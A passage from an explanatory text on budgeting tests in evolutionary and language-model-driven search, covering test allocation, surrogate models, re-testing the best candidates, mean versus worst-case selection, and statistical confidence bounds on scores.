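- Use few tests in early generations and more later, or give more tests to candidates whose scores vary most.
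- Spread the test conditions evenly over their range instead of drawing each one independently, and use the same set for every candidate in a generation.
- Estimate a candidate's score partly from earlier results for similar candidates.
- Replace some expensive tests with a cheap approximate model.

These methods can help the search, but they don't provide the independent tests that the 299-test guarantee requires. An approximate model also makes the same error every time, so repeating the test does not help. Researchers disagree about whether it is better to use a fixed number of tests to evaluate each candidate more times or to evaluate more candidates, and the survey includes results supporting each choice.

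The final check also uses part of the budget. When Pagliuca and Nolfi re-tested the best pole-balancer of every generation, the best controller often came from the last part of a run, but sometimes from the middle or even the beginning. Testing only the final generation would have missed it.

Searches that use language models are expensive. In *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026), each task took about four days on 16 graphics processors and $2,500 in language-model fees. The evaluator estimated a receiver's error rate by simulating many random transmissions, and more accurate estimates took longer. A receiver would have to pass about 300,000 tests without an error to show that its error rate is below one in 100,000 transmissions.

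Evolving solutions on a wider range of tests can also lower their performance under normal conditions. When FunSearch evolved packing rules on varied problems, the new rules avoided the worst failures of the old one but were barely better than Best Fit. Suppose a specialised controller scores 95 in normal conditions and 20 with a failed sensor, while a more general one scores 90 and 80. If the sensor has failed in 1 per cent of tests, the specialised controller has the higher mean, 94.25 against 89.9. The general controller has the higher mean only if the sensor has failed in more than about 7.7 per cent of tests. A search that maximised the worst score would select the general controller however rare those tests were.

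Engineers who select on the mean can include dangerous conditions more often than they occur, but must then decide how much normal performance to give up. Selecting on the worst case avoids that decision but can be unstable, which is why RAISE uses the mean.

Engineers can also learn more from random tests about the mean score than about the worst case. If scores range from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 600 new tests are enough to be 95 per cent confident that the true mean is no more than 0.05 below the measured mean. No number of random tests gives a similar limit for the worst case. If the lowest of 299 new scores is 0.6, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of conditions would give a lower score, but some of those conditions could give zero.
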